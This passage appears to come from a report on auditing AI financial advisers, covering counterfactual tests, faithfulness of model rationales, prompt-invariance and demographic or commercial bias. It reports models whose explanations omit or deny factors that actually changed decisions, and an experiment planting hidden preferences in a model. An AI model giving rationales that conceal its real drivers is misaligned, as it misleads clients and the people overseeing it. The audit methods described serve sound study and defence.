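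To decide whether a factor has a real effect, the researchers use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision flipped. Suppose an auditor adds "my brother-in-law works at a bank" to 1,000 client profiles and records whether the adviser recommends at least 40% in shares. In 60 pairs, only the version with the remark reaches 40%. In 25 pairs, only the version without it does. If the remark had no effect, random variation would flip about as many pairs in one direction as in the other. The test statistic is

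(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 14.4

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. An auditor who tests 100 factors needs a stricter limit of about 12.1, because some would otherwise pass by chance. The remark's value exceeds both limits, and its net effect is 35 clients in 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points.

Arcuschin and colleagues' second condition for flagging a factor is that the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

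One study tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. In the loan task, it added a line about the applicant's religion to 2,500 invented applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the same applications 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion than when the applicant belonged to a majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version but found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would see ordinary credit reasoning.

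The search also found factors that an auditor working from an application form would probably miss. Two Gemma 3 models had approval rates 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when the application had a formal tone.

To test the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain factors without mentioning them. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. It also correctly flagged none of the 40 preferences in a second set, where the model was instructed to state the preference openly. This is good evidence that the search can find hidden drivers, although planted preferences may be easier to find than ones that arose in training. The search also can't find a factor that the first language model never proposes, and it will miss some small effects because its statistical thresholds are strict.

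For a portfolio, the auditor could measure the recommended shareholding instead of the approval decision and test whether the average difference within pairs is larger than expected by chance. The researchers expect the method to work with any such measurement.

### How to decide what counts as a mention

The 30% limit is a lenient choice for financial advice. A driver that the adviser cites for 35% of the affected clients would pass, even though the other 65% would not be told about it. Arcuschin and colleagues also count a mention in either version of a pair, but a real client receives only one version. They examine the model's reasoning text, which revealed much more than the final answer did in Young's planted-hint experiments, so an auditor of client rationales would need to score the rationales themselves.

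Their definition also counts a denial as a mention. If a model writes that religion was "not a factor" but religion did change the decision, the case still counts as one where the model cited religion. A false denial is worse for a client than no mention, so an auditor should count the two separately.

Another language model usually decides whether a rationale mentions a factor, because reading thousands of rationales by hand is impractical. When two of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand, GPT-5 mini, the model used for the search, matched their joint verdict 84% of the time. The best alternatives reached 90%. GPT-5 mini's errors were mostly false mentions, where it marked a factor as cited and the humans did not. Reasoning from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was particularly hard to label because it often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

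The researchers accepted this because false mentions make the search less likely to flag a model wrongly. A firm auditing its own adviser should worry more about missing a real problem. Suppose the rationales actually cite a driver for 20% of affected clients, and the judge model wrongly sees a mention in 15% of the remaining rationales. The measured rate becomes 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 32%, which is above the limit, so the audit excludes the driver.

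Vague financial language makes it harder to judge whether a rationale names the driver. "Given your circumstances" might refer to almost anything, and "a steadier portfolio" might or might not refer to the client's cautious answer. The auditor needs a written rule for such phrases, and at least two people should apply it to a few hundred rationales before the auditor uses a model to do it. The sample should include plenty of clients whose recommendation changed because of the driver, since errors in those cases affect the result most.

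### Does the explanation help predict other decisions?

A faithful rationale should help someone predict what the adviser would do for a similar client. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. A second model, the predictor, sees a case and the tested model's answer, and guesses how the tested model will answer a similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the proportion of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

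score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

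In the running example, the predictor would see the client, the 28% recommendation, and a second client who is identical except that they retire in fourteen years. The rationale "Because you retire in four years" suggests that the second client should hold more in shares. If the adviser responds only to the cautious answer, it will recommend 28% for the second client too, and the rationale will have misled the predictor.

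Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering health, business and ethics. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 and choosing whom a car should hit. Paired cases differed in no more than two features. Except for the ethics questions, the cases came from real data, so the test avoided the bizarre combinations that artificial edits can create. It could also detect some effects that appear only when two details change together. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%.

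Some explanations instead led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the researchers call these highly misleading. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

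An explanation can help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by substituting explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. Across all five families, the gap ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that models' explanations contain some information about their own decisions that outside models can't supply. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain from explanations was still there when they came from a model with no access to how the tested model had reached its answer. An auditor should run the same control before attributing a high score to faithful explanations.

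Random variation also limits the score, since nobody can perfectly predict an adviser that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always guessed the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. Average scores also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, so a result from one field is weak evidence about another.

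A more direct test is to ask the model for a change to the input that would alter its answer, then make that change and see whether the answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten open models on film reviews and short logical inferences. Larger models succeeded more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When models were first asked to identify their reasons, their edits focused on the words that people had marked as important. Those edits looked better to humans but changed the model's answer less often. Similarly, a firm that rewrites its prompts until reviewers like the rationales could end up with rationales that are worse at identifying what moved the recommendation.

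### Can the good and bad results both be right?

Mayne and colleagues present their results as a positive case for self-explanations, while Arcuschin and colleagues say that monitoring a model through its stated reasoning is unreliable. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can name the main drivers well enough to help with most predictions and still omit a factor, such as religion, that shifts approvals by 3.7 percentage points. That omission would matter a great deal to a lender, but it would barely affect a predictive score, and wouldn't affect it at all if no pair of cases differed in religion. A good predictive score therefore can't rule out unmentioned drivers, though the rest of an explanation can still be useful when one is found.

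The results from AlMarri and colleagues deserve the least weight of the pessimistic findings, because the study never asked the models about their own predictions. The results from Pawar and colleagues are the better guide for a firm. They suggest that a rationale fairly summarizes what usually influences the adviser's recommendations but doesn't reliably identify what mattered most for a particular client.

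A newer model won't necessarily explain itself better. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models that Matton and colleagues tested, scored highest on both sets of questions. Mayne and colleagues found that the smallest open models explained themselves worst, but saw no clear trend with size among commercial models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these experiments, so the exact scores are out of date.

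### What has been tested on portfolio advice?

None of these scores comes from portfolio advice. Pawar and colleagues studied the choice of a human adviser, Arcuschin and colleagues studied loan approvals, and Mayne and colleagues' business tasks included predicting incomes and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. In another financial study, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) altered key facts in synthetic money-laundering alerts and checked whether the decision and its explanation changed coherently. Their system scored 0.76, but deciding whether to escalate an alert is very different from choosing shares.

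The portfolio studies described earlier mostly measured what moved the advice but did not score each rationale against it. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* comes closer to doing this, finding that explanations cited local conditions that barely affected the portfolios.

Portfolio advice may also be harder to score than a loan decision. Many client details support the same recommendation, so cases where either of two details would be enough to produce it are probably common. The models often round to multiples of five, which can hide the effect of a detail that matters only a little.

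A firm can test its own adviser with a fairly small experiment. With 100 client profiles, ten details to change one at a time, and five runs of each original and altered case, it would need 5,500 runs. If it saves the rationale from every run, it can use the same data to measure how much each detail changes the recommendation, count how often the rationales mention that detail, and test whether the rationales predict the recommendations in the altered cases.

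## Does the advice stay the same when nothing relevant about the client has changed?

The example client could write "I retire in four years and I don't like taking risks" or "I don't like taking risks, and I'll stop work in four years". The facts are the same, so the recommendation should be too. If one message reliably leads to 28% in shares and the other to 35%, the wording is influencing the advice, and the rationale is very unlikely to include this. A *prompt-invariance test* looks for such influences by changing only things that should not matter and checking whether the recommendation stays the same.

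Software testers call this general approach metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output, which is normal in investment advice, because the tester only has to know how two outputs should relate. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a failure as a case where the inputs have the required relation but the outputs don't. Here, both inputs contain the same client facts, so both outputs should give the same shareholding.

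### Measuring the noise floor first

The noise floor can be high when the adviser replies in prose. Choukhmane and colleagues sent each person's request through their system five times, and the recommended shareholding had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Repeating only the step in which the second model converted the written advice into figures gave 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice itself. With a noise floor that high, part of the example client's 28% would be due to chance rather than to any fact about the client.

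To test a rewording, the auditor runs both versions several times. Suppose the adviser recommends 26%, 28% and 30% for the first wording, and 31%, 33% and 35% for the second. On average, answers to the same wording differ by 2.7 points, while answers to different wordings differ by 5. This suggests that the wording has an effect, but three runs of each wording for one client are weak evidence, so the auditor repeats the comparison for perhaps 100 clients and averages the results.

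Averaging the differences with their signs kept also helps, because it reveals a rewording that shifts the advice for all clients in the same direction, even by an amount too small to notice in any one case. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points, 100 clients and one run of each version, an average shift of about 2 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. But a rewording that raised the figure for half the clients by 10 points and lowered it for the rest by 10 would have a signed average of zero, so the auditor needs both measures.

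### When does a rewording carry information?

The test works only if the change is irrelevant to the advice, which is hard to ensure. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can accidentally shift the meaning, and that two different outputs can both be acceptable. Each of the usual changes can be relevant in some circumstances.

| Change | Example | When it could be relevant |
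|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I don't like risk" or "I'm not keen on risk" | One phrase is stronger than the other |
| Order of facts | The retirement date before or after the savings | The client lists goals in order of priority |
| Format | A table or a paragraph | A blank cell suggests that the client declined to answer |
| Language | English or Spanish | The language suggests a country with different taxes and products |
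| First or third person | "I am 61" or "the client is 61" | The second version suggests that a professional is asking |
| Order of products | The cautious fund first or last on the menu | The firm's instructions say that the menu is ranked |

The most common mistake in rewording a client's message is adding a small detail. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, requests that mentioned financial hardship led to a recommended saving rate about 10 percentage points lower than requests from otherwise similar people. Requests that mentioned risk preferences at all were associated with a recommended allocation to shares about 2 percentage points lower. If an auditor adds "money has been a bit tight" when rewording a message, a change in the advice may be entirely proper.

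As a safeguard, two people can separately list the client facts in each version, and discard or repair any pair of versions whose lists differ. They should do this before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that a failed test wasn't fair. For borderline cases, the firm can ask whether it would be willing to give the difference to the client as a reason for the different advice. It could defend telling a client that the advice changed because they put safety first on their list, but not because they used a table.

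### Wording, language and format

The largest recent test of wording is *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which varied only how the prompt stated the odds. In one case, a person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that there won't be one. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about serious decisions, a quarter of them financial and the rest about health, law, and education or careers. They used four different probabilities for each and asked seven models to answer yes, no or uncertain.

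The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.6% flipped between yes and no. The rest moved into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. An auditor who counted only reversals would have missed almost all of these changes. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers pooled the four subjects, so the rate for financial questions alone could be higher or lower.

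Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, the advice differed 7.1% of the time between repeats of the same version and 34.3% of the time between the two versions.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they told the models to ignore the phrasing and use the underlying probabilities, the answers still changed in 22.8% of cases. Stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced this to 6.7%, about the level of the noise. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the change made the two versions the same prompt. The remedy is still sensible, because a client's phrasing is much less likely to affect the advice if a firm's software can put the client's facts into a standard form before they reach the model.

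Changing the grammatical person or language of a request could greatly change older models' answers. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models how large a refund would justify making a user wait an extra hour for an appointment. GPT-4o's answer was €5.32 with the basic prompt, €2.49 when the user asked in the first person, and €10.88 in Dutch. DeepSeek-V3's answer instead rose in the first person, from €1.82 to €4.41. Some of the first-person difference may come from a change in the model's role, because the basic prompt told the model to decide for the user, whereas the first-person prompt asked for help with a decision.

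The evidence on language is mixed. The 21-country portfolio study described earlier found nearly the same advice in every language. But *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that when models imitated real people's choices about risk, Chinese prompts produced results further from those choices than English prompts did, even though most of the original data was in Chinese. Imitating people is a different task from advising them, so a firm with clients in several languages would have to run its own tests in each one.

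Layout can also affect a model's choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave small open models choices between risk and return, and found that a model's estimated risk aversion depended on whether the options appeared in a compact table or in sentences.

### The order of the options

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, asked models which of two companies was the better investment, then asked again with the names in reverse order. They tested every pair of 18 large US companies on ten criteria, such as growth, dividends and risk, and ran each prompt three times. They measured how much more likely a model was to choose a company when it was named first than when it was named second.

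For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, being named first added 62 to 83 percentage points to a company's chance of being chosen, depending on the criterion. The effect was nearly as large for the 7B model on some criteria. At 14B, it was within about 2 points of zero for eight of the ten criteria, but still 28 points for risk. Rephrasing the question cut the risk effect to 6 points. When told to act as a conservative adviser and judge companies on growth, the 14B model favoured the company named second by 49 points.

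These are old, small models, and larger ones do much better on general questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer between options A and D in an exam. With a prompt to reason step by step, the position changed GPT-5.2's score by at most 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, a model trained to reason at length.

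The order of the options may still affect financial advice. An exam question has one right answer, and a capable model that knows it can choose it wherever it appears. But a client may have several suitable funds that differ only slightly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the effect of position was concentrated in choices like this, where the two options were almost equally attractive.

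Long menus may add to the problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from lists of up to 160 options, and their preference for options near the front grew as the lists got longer. The tasks were not financial, but the effect could matter for banks that offer hundreds of funds. A firm can easily test its AI adviser by shuffling the menu and checking whether the same funds still rank highest. It should also shuffle the client's facts, since none of these experiments isolated how the order of those facts affects the recommended portfolio.

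### The same client on two different days

Rewording a message doesn't change the client's answers, but clients also give different answers when little about them has changed. The risk question matters most here because its answer dominates many models' recommendations. Bakshi and colleagues measured how much advice changes when the same person answers that question twice.

They used real answers from two studies. In a US government survey, 3,712 people chose among four statements in 2007, from taking "substantial financial risks" to taking none, and 41% of them chose a different statement in 2009. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that people stayed in exactly the same order from most to least willing to take risks. The financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. But a laboratory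 study with no crisis in between found similar shifts. After six months, 36% of 171 people had moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers then built profiles of 800 households from the US survey. They gave each profile to seven models twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept every other fact at its 2007 value. They call the average change in the recommended shareholding the *swing*. They also sent identical prompts twice for the first 200 households to measure the noise floor. The table gives the results in percentage points.

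| Model | Swing, all households | Swing, households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The swing was far above the noise floor for every model. Depending on the model, the recommended shareholding moved by 20 points or more for 23% to 35% of households. The laboratory answers gave similar swings, from 11 to 18 points.

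Younger clients had the least stable advice. The average swing was 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and those changes also had a larger effect on the models' advice.

Bakshi and colleagues repeated the test on 100 households with three rewritten prompts. In one, they told the model that it was a fiduciary who must act in the client's best interest. In another, they had the client speak in the first person, and in the third, they asked for a split between shares, bonds and cash. These rewrites changed the swing by −1.4 to +2.5 points, which is small compared with the swing itself.

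This is good evidence that the strong response to the risk answer doesn't depend on one particular prompt. It is much weaker evidence that wording doesn't affect the advice, because the researchers report the change in the swing, not the change in the recommendations. If the first-person version had raised every recommendation by 10 points, the swing between the two answers would have stayed the same.

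### How much should the advice move?

The risk answer is a proper reason for advice, so a swing of zero would be wrong. Bakshi and colleagues estimate a reasonable swing with classical test theory, which treats a stated answer as a true attitude plus random error. The less reliable the answer, the more an adviser should rely on what the client's other facts suggest:

estimated attitude = *m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

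Here *x* is the stated answer and *m* is the answer predicted from the client's age, income, wealth and other facts. The reliability ρ is the correlation between the two sets of answers, which was 0.47. R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts explain, which was 0.21. This gives λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. Suppose the statements are numbered from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk. If the predicted answer is 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate of their attitude is about 2.33.

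The benchmark is how much each model's advice would swing if it used this estimate instead of the stated answer. Calculating this required knowing how each model would respond to a client's true attitude. The researchers approximated that response by telling each model that answers to the risk question were very reliable, then fitting a simple formula to its advice. The actual swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times the benchmark.

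That comparison rests on five assumptions:

- The stated answer is the true attitude plus an error unrelated to that attitude.
- The error is also unrelated to the client's other facts.
- The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two sets of answers measures the reliability of one answer.
- The model's advice when told that the answer is very reliable shows how it would respond to the true attitude.

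The fourth assumption seems the weakest, because it counts every change of answer between 2007 and 2009 as error. With the laboratory study's reliability of 0.57, the swings were 1.8 to 2.4 times the benchmark. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than in any repeat test of a single question that the researchers know of, they were 1.3 to 1.5 times the benchmark for six models and 1.08 times for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

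The size of the ratio is also less informative than it appears, because any model that takes the answer at face value will exceed the benchmark by a factor of about 1/λ, which is 3. The models' responses to different levels of reliability are more informative. Five of the seven models responded almost exactly as strongly to an ordinary answer as to one described as very reliable, so they treated a single answer on a form as nearly certain. The two Claude models responded somewhat less strongly to the ordinary answer.

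### Can a firm steady the advice?

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose differently a couple of years later. The warning cut the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

As a serious side effect, the average recommended share allocation rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those most willing to take it. The models moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio and gave more weight to age. The higher allocation might be an improvement for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides a plain refusal from a client who meant it, and a single answer isn't enough to tell the two apart.

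In the laboratory profiles, adding three more questions about everyday investments also reduced the swing for most models. But it made different clients' recommendations more alike by about the same proportion, and it lowered the average shareholding by 6 to 12 points. The advice became more cautious without clearly distinguishing better between clients. Several questions that measure the same attitude might work better, though the researchers did not test this. By a standard formula, the average of three equally good questions would have a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for one.

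Asking the client about a changed answer worked best. In a scripted test with 200 households, the prompt showed the client's previous answer and a new one that differed by one level. The adviser asked whether the client had deliberately changed their answer, misunderstood or was unsure. In one version, the client said they had misread the statements and the old answer still held. In another, the client said they had changed their mind.

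Without the question, the new answer moved the shareholding by 33.5 points on average. This is larger than the earlier swings because every client's answer changed. With the question, the movement fell to 1.9 points when the client corrected the mistake, but was still 36.8 points when the client confirmed the change. The written warning, by contrast, roughly halved the response to both mistakes and genuine changes. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the extra information.

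The conditions were ideal because the researchers wrote the adviser's question, and the client's reply was unambiguous and repeated the correct statement in full. Real clients may not know why they answered differently, and a hesitant one might claim a misunderstanding just to seem consistent. A new client has no previous answer to compare, so the firm would need another trigger for the question, such as a bold answer from someone who needs the money in two years. Still, a clarifying question is the only one of these remedies that gives the adviser a better reason for its recommendation, and the rationale can truthfully cite the client's reply.

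### What a stable adviser can still get wrong

An adviser that recommends 28% in shares to everyone passes every invariance test. Invariance tests are therefore useful only alongside tests in which the advice should change. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes CheckList, an established method for testing language software, which includes invariance tests and "directional expectation" tests. For the example client, a directional test might move retirement from four years away to fourteen and require that the recommended percentage in shares doesn't fall.

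Bakshi and colleagues guard against the same problem by dividing the swing by the spread of advice across different people. If a firm makes its adviser steadier by giving everyone similar portfolios, the swing and the spread both shrink, and the ratio barely improves. Ross and Lo found that web search made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients, which a firm that looked only at stability might have counted as progress.

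Consistent advice can still be wrong. An adviser that responds only to the client's cautious answer and ignores the retirement date will do so however the client phrases the message. Some remedies for instability even hide its cause. Suppose the model favours whichever fund is listed first, and the firm responds by always listing the funds in the same order. The advice becomes repeatable, but the model still favours the first fund, and an auditor would notice this only by shuffling the list.

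A stable recommendation does not make the rationale faithful either. The example client could get 28% "because you retire in four years" in response to ten different wordings, even if the retirement date had no effect in any of them. The reasons can also change while the figure stays the same. In the earlier study of matching clients with human advisers, the reasons a model listed often differed when it ran the same case again. An auditor who saves the rationales from the repeated runs can check for this without running the model again. If one run attributes the 28% only to the retirement date and the next attributes it only to the cautious answer, the firm has reason to doubt both explanations.

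## Do client traits or commercial interests influence the advice without being mentioned?

Client traits and the firm's own commercial interests are the drivers that a firm would least like to find. They are unlikely to appear in a rationale, so the firm has to look for them deliberately. Suppose the example client would have received 33% in shares as a man, or from a firm that earned the same on every portfolio. In either case, the rationale would still be "because you retire in four years".

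### Gender and race in requests for advice

Gender can affect advice because men and women write different requests, or because the model responds differently to the same request. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of their survey requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, replacing the age, income and savings in each request with the simulated person's own. They did the same with race labels.

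The table shows the effects on one year's advice, in percentage points of savings held in diversified share funds.

| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the request | Effect of the added label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black compared with White | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian compared with White | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About two-thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote and one-third from the label. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often wrote "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto".

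The split may understate the model's contribution. The wording of a request can suggest the writer's gender. If the model infers gender from the wording and recommends fewer shares as a result, the study attributes the effect to what people wrote rather than to the model.

Across a simulated working life, the requests that women wrote led to shareholdings 2.94 points lower on average than the requests that men wrote, and to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60. These simulations used the original requests without added labels, so the two-thirds split doesn't apply to them.

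An average label effect of half a point could hide larger differences for some clients. Models often round to multiples of five, so it could mean that about one woman in nine gets 5 points less than a man would. The effect is also hard to detect, because with the noise floor in that study, an auditor would need roughly 2,300 pairs for an 80% chance of finding it.

### Why a label test can miss names and dialect

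The race labels had almost no effect. The estimate for the Black label rules out an effect much larger than 0.4 points in either direction, but the effect of the Asian label could be as large as half a point.

This result covers only explicit statements. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that AI companies often train their models not to treat people differently by race, and that this training targets signals like "I am Black". Few real clients write that sentence, and they are more likely to signal their race through a name, dialect or neighbourhood, which the training may not cover. In the automated search for unmentioned drivers described earlier, a formal tone alone raised two models' loan approval rates.

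Testing names takes more care than testing labels, because a name can also suggest age, class or region. An auditor should use several names for each group that are similar in these other respects. To test dialect, the auditor rewrites the same message in another dialect, with the same safeguards as in any other rewording test.

### What the model assumes when facts are missing

Race and gender labels from US studies don't cover the traits that matter most in other countries. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 GPT-4o responses to invented Indian clients who all made the same request. The clients differed in gender, age, education, employment and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. One set also varied caste, and another varied the client's home district across all 777 districts in the data. The model gave each client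 advice and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after following it.

In the set without caste or district, the model assumed that men started with 60.1% more money on average than otherwise identical women, and projected that they would have 46.8% more after the advice. A few large estimates raise these averages. The median gaps were 8% before the advice and 20% after.

The client's caste also affected the model's projections. India's official categories include Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and people outside them fall into the General category. Compared with General clients, the model projected about 73,000 rupees less after the advice for clients from Other Backward Classes and about 114,000 less for those from Scheduled Castes, with almost the same gap for Scheduled Tribes. When the prompt didn't state a caste, the model treated the client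 much like a General one. An auditor should therefore include a prompt with no label, since comparing only two labelled prompts wouldn't show which group the model treats as the default.

Adding the client's district to the profiles cut the gender gap after advice from 46.8% to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it doesn't know where the client lives. That may be right, but age probably explains some of the reduction, because the district profiles seem to have covered only young adults, while the other profiles covered ages 18 to 70 and had gaps that grew with age.

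None of these figures is a recommended shareholding, and GPT-4o is an old model. The benchmark is still useful because a model's assumptions about a client's money can affect its advice. If a model assumes that a woman has less in savings, it may recommend less risk for her. A firm can prevent that error by asking every client about their savings and checking that the model receives the answer.

The advice also differed by gender. A second language model compared the responses for matched men and women, and judged that the first model more often steered men towards investing and starting a business, and women towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial education. A keyword count found little difference in topics, so this finding depends on the second model's judgements. Human reviewers agreed with those judgements in 97% of 200 sampled cases.

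### When is a difference between clients justified?

Choukhmane and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gender label's effect. The model may use gender as a proxy for something relevant, such as the client's job security or attitude to risk, or it may repeat a stereotype from its training data.

An auditor can test the first explanation by supplying the missing facts. If the man and the woman both state the same risk tolerance, income and job security, the model has much less to guess, so any remaining gap is hard to defend. Even if the gap disappears, the firm has a reason to change its intake form to ask for these facts, because an accurate guess about the average woman is a poor basis for advising a particular woman.

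A rationale such as "we recommend fewer shares because you are a woman" might be faithful, but it wouldn't justify the advice. Whether the advice is unlawful depends on the country and the product.

Differences in advice that come from what clients write are harder to judge. A woman who mentions a loan has given the adviser a good reason for caution. But two clients with the same debts, savings and risk tolerance should get the same advice, even if one writes about groceries and the other about "portfolio strategy". The firm can check this by putting both clients' facts into a standard form and generating the advice again. If the difference disappears, it came from the wording or from something the form leaves out, and a person can read the original messages to see which.

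Deleting the gender field doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the rest of the message may still reveal the client's gender. Another option is to remove trait information inside the model, but this requires access to its internals.

### Schwab's cash allocations

A firm can hide the commercial interest behind its advice without using a language model. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes how the US broker Charles Schwab ran its robo-adviser from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their portfolio stayed in cash, and it advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees.

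Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. But Schwab profited from the cash because an affiliated bank lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million civil penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) says that the order acknowledged the company had addressed the matters years earlier.

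A feature-level audit could easily have missed this, because the important factor was what Schwab earned from cash. An auditor would have had to compare the cash in clients' portfolios with the amount they would have held if cash earned Schwab nothing. The firm's internal analyses would have been better evidence than results from any number of test clients.

The same thing could happen with an AI adviser that chooses from portfolios like these. The model might tell a client that the cash "cushions you against a fall in the market", without any instructions about the bank's profit. Inspecting the model wouldn't reveal the commercial interest, because the firm acted on it when designing the portfolios.

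*Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many robo-advisers, particularly those connected to large financial institutions, still earn money from affiliated funds and from cash that they deposit at below-market rates. The SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in the algorithms but withdrew them in 2025 after industry opposition, which left the existing fiduciary duty in force.

### Preferences for particular products

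A model can also favour certain products without being told to. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 567,000 samples by sending 16,200 prompts five times to each of seven models. The prompts covered shares, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and whole portfolios, and varied in details such as the budget, the investment term and the client's risk tolerance.

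The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 when a few products get nearly everything. The index, weighted by the amount invested, averaged 0.93 across the single asset classes. All the models tended to favour Apple and Microsoft shares, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

The high index is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A good adviser might recommend the same few cheap index funds to most people and score just as high. The index also depends on how many different products a model mentions, which ranged from 278 to 2,961 for shares. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, so even a fund that tracks the market would hold a lot of both. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

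Newer models also recommend specific products without being asked. Blumberg reports that the models in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues often suggested Vanguard or Fidelity index funds. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, considers these recommendations reasonable but sees a potential conflict of interest, because AI companies may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products.

An auditor can test whether a brand name drives a recommendation by swapping names between products. Suppose two funds have the same holdings, but one charges 0.2% a year under an outside name and the other charges 0.7% under the firm's own name. The auditor runs the case, swaps the two names, and runs it again. An adviser is responding to the fee if it always picks the 0.2% fund, and to the brand if it always picks the fund with the firm's name. The auditor should also reverse the order of the funds,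 as in a prompt-invariance test.

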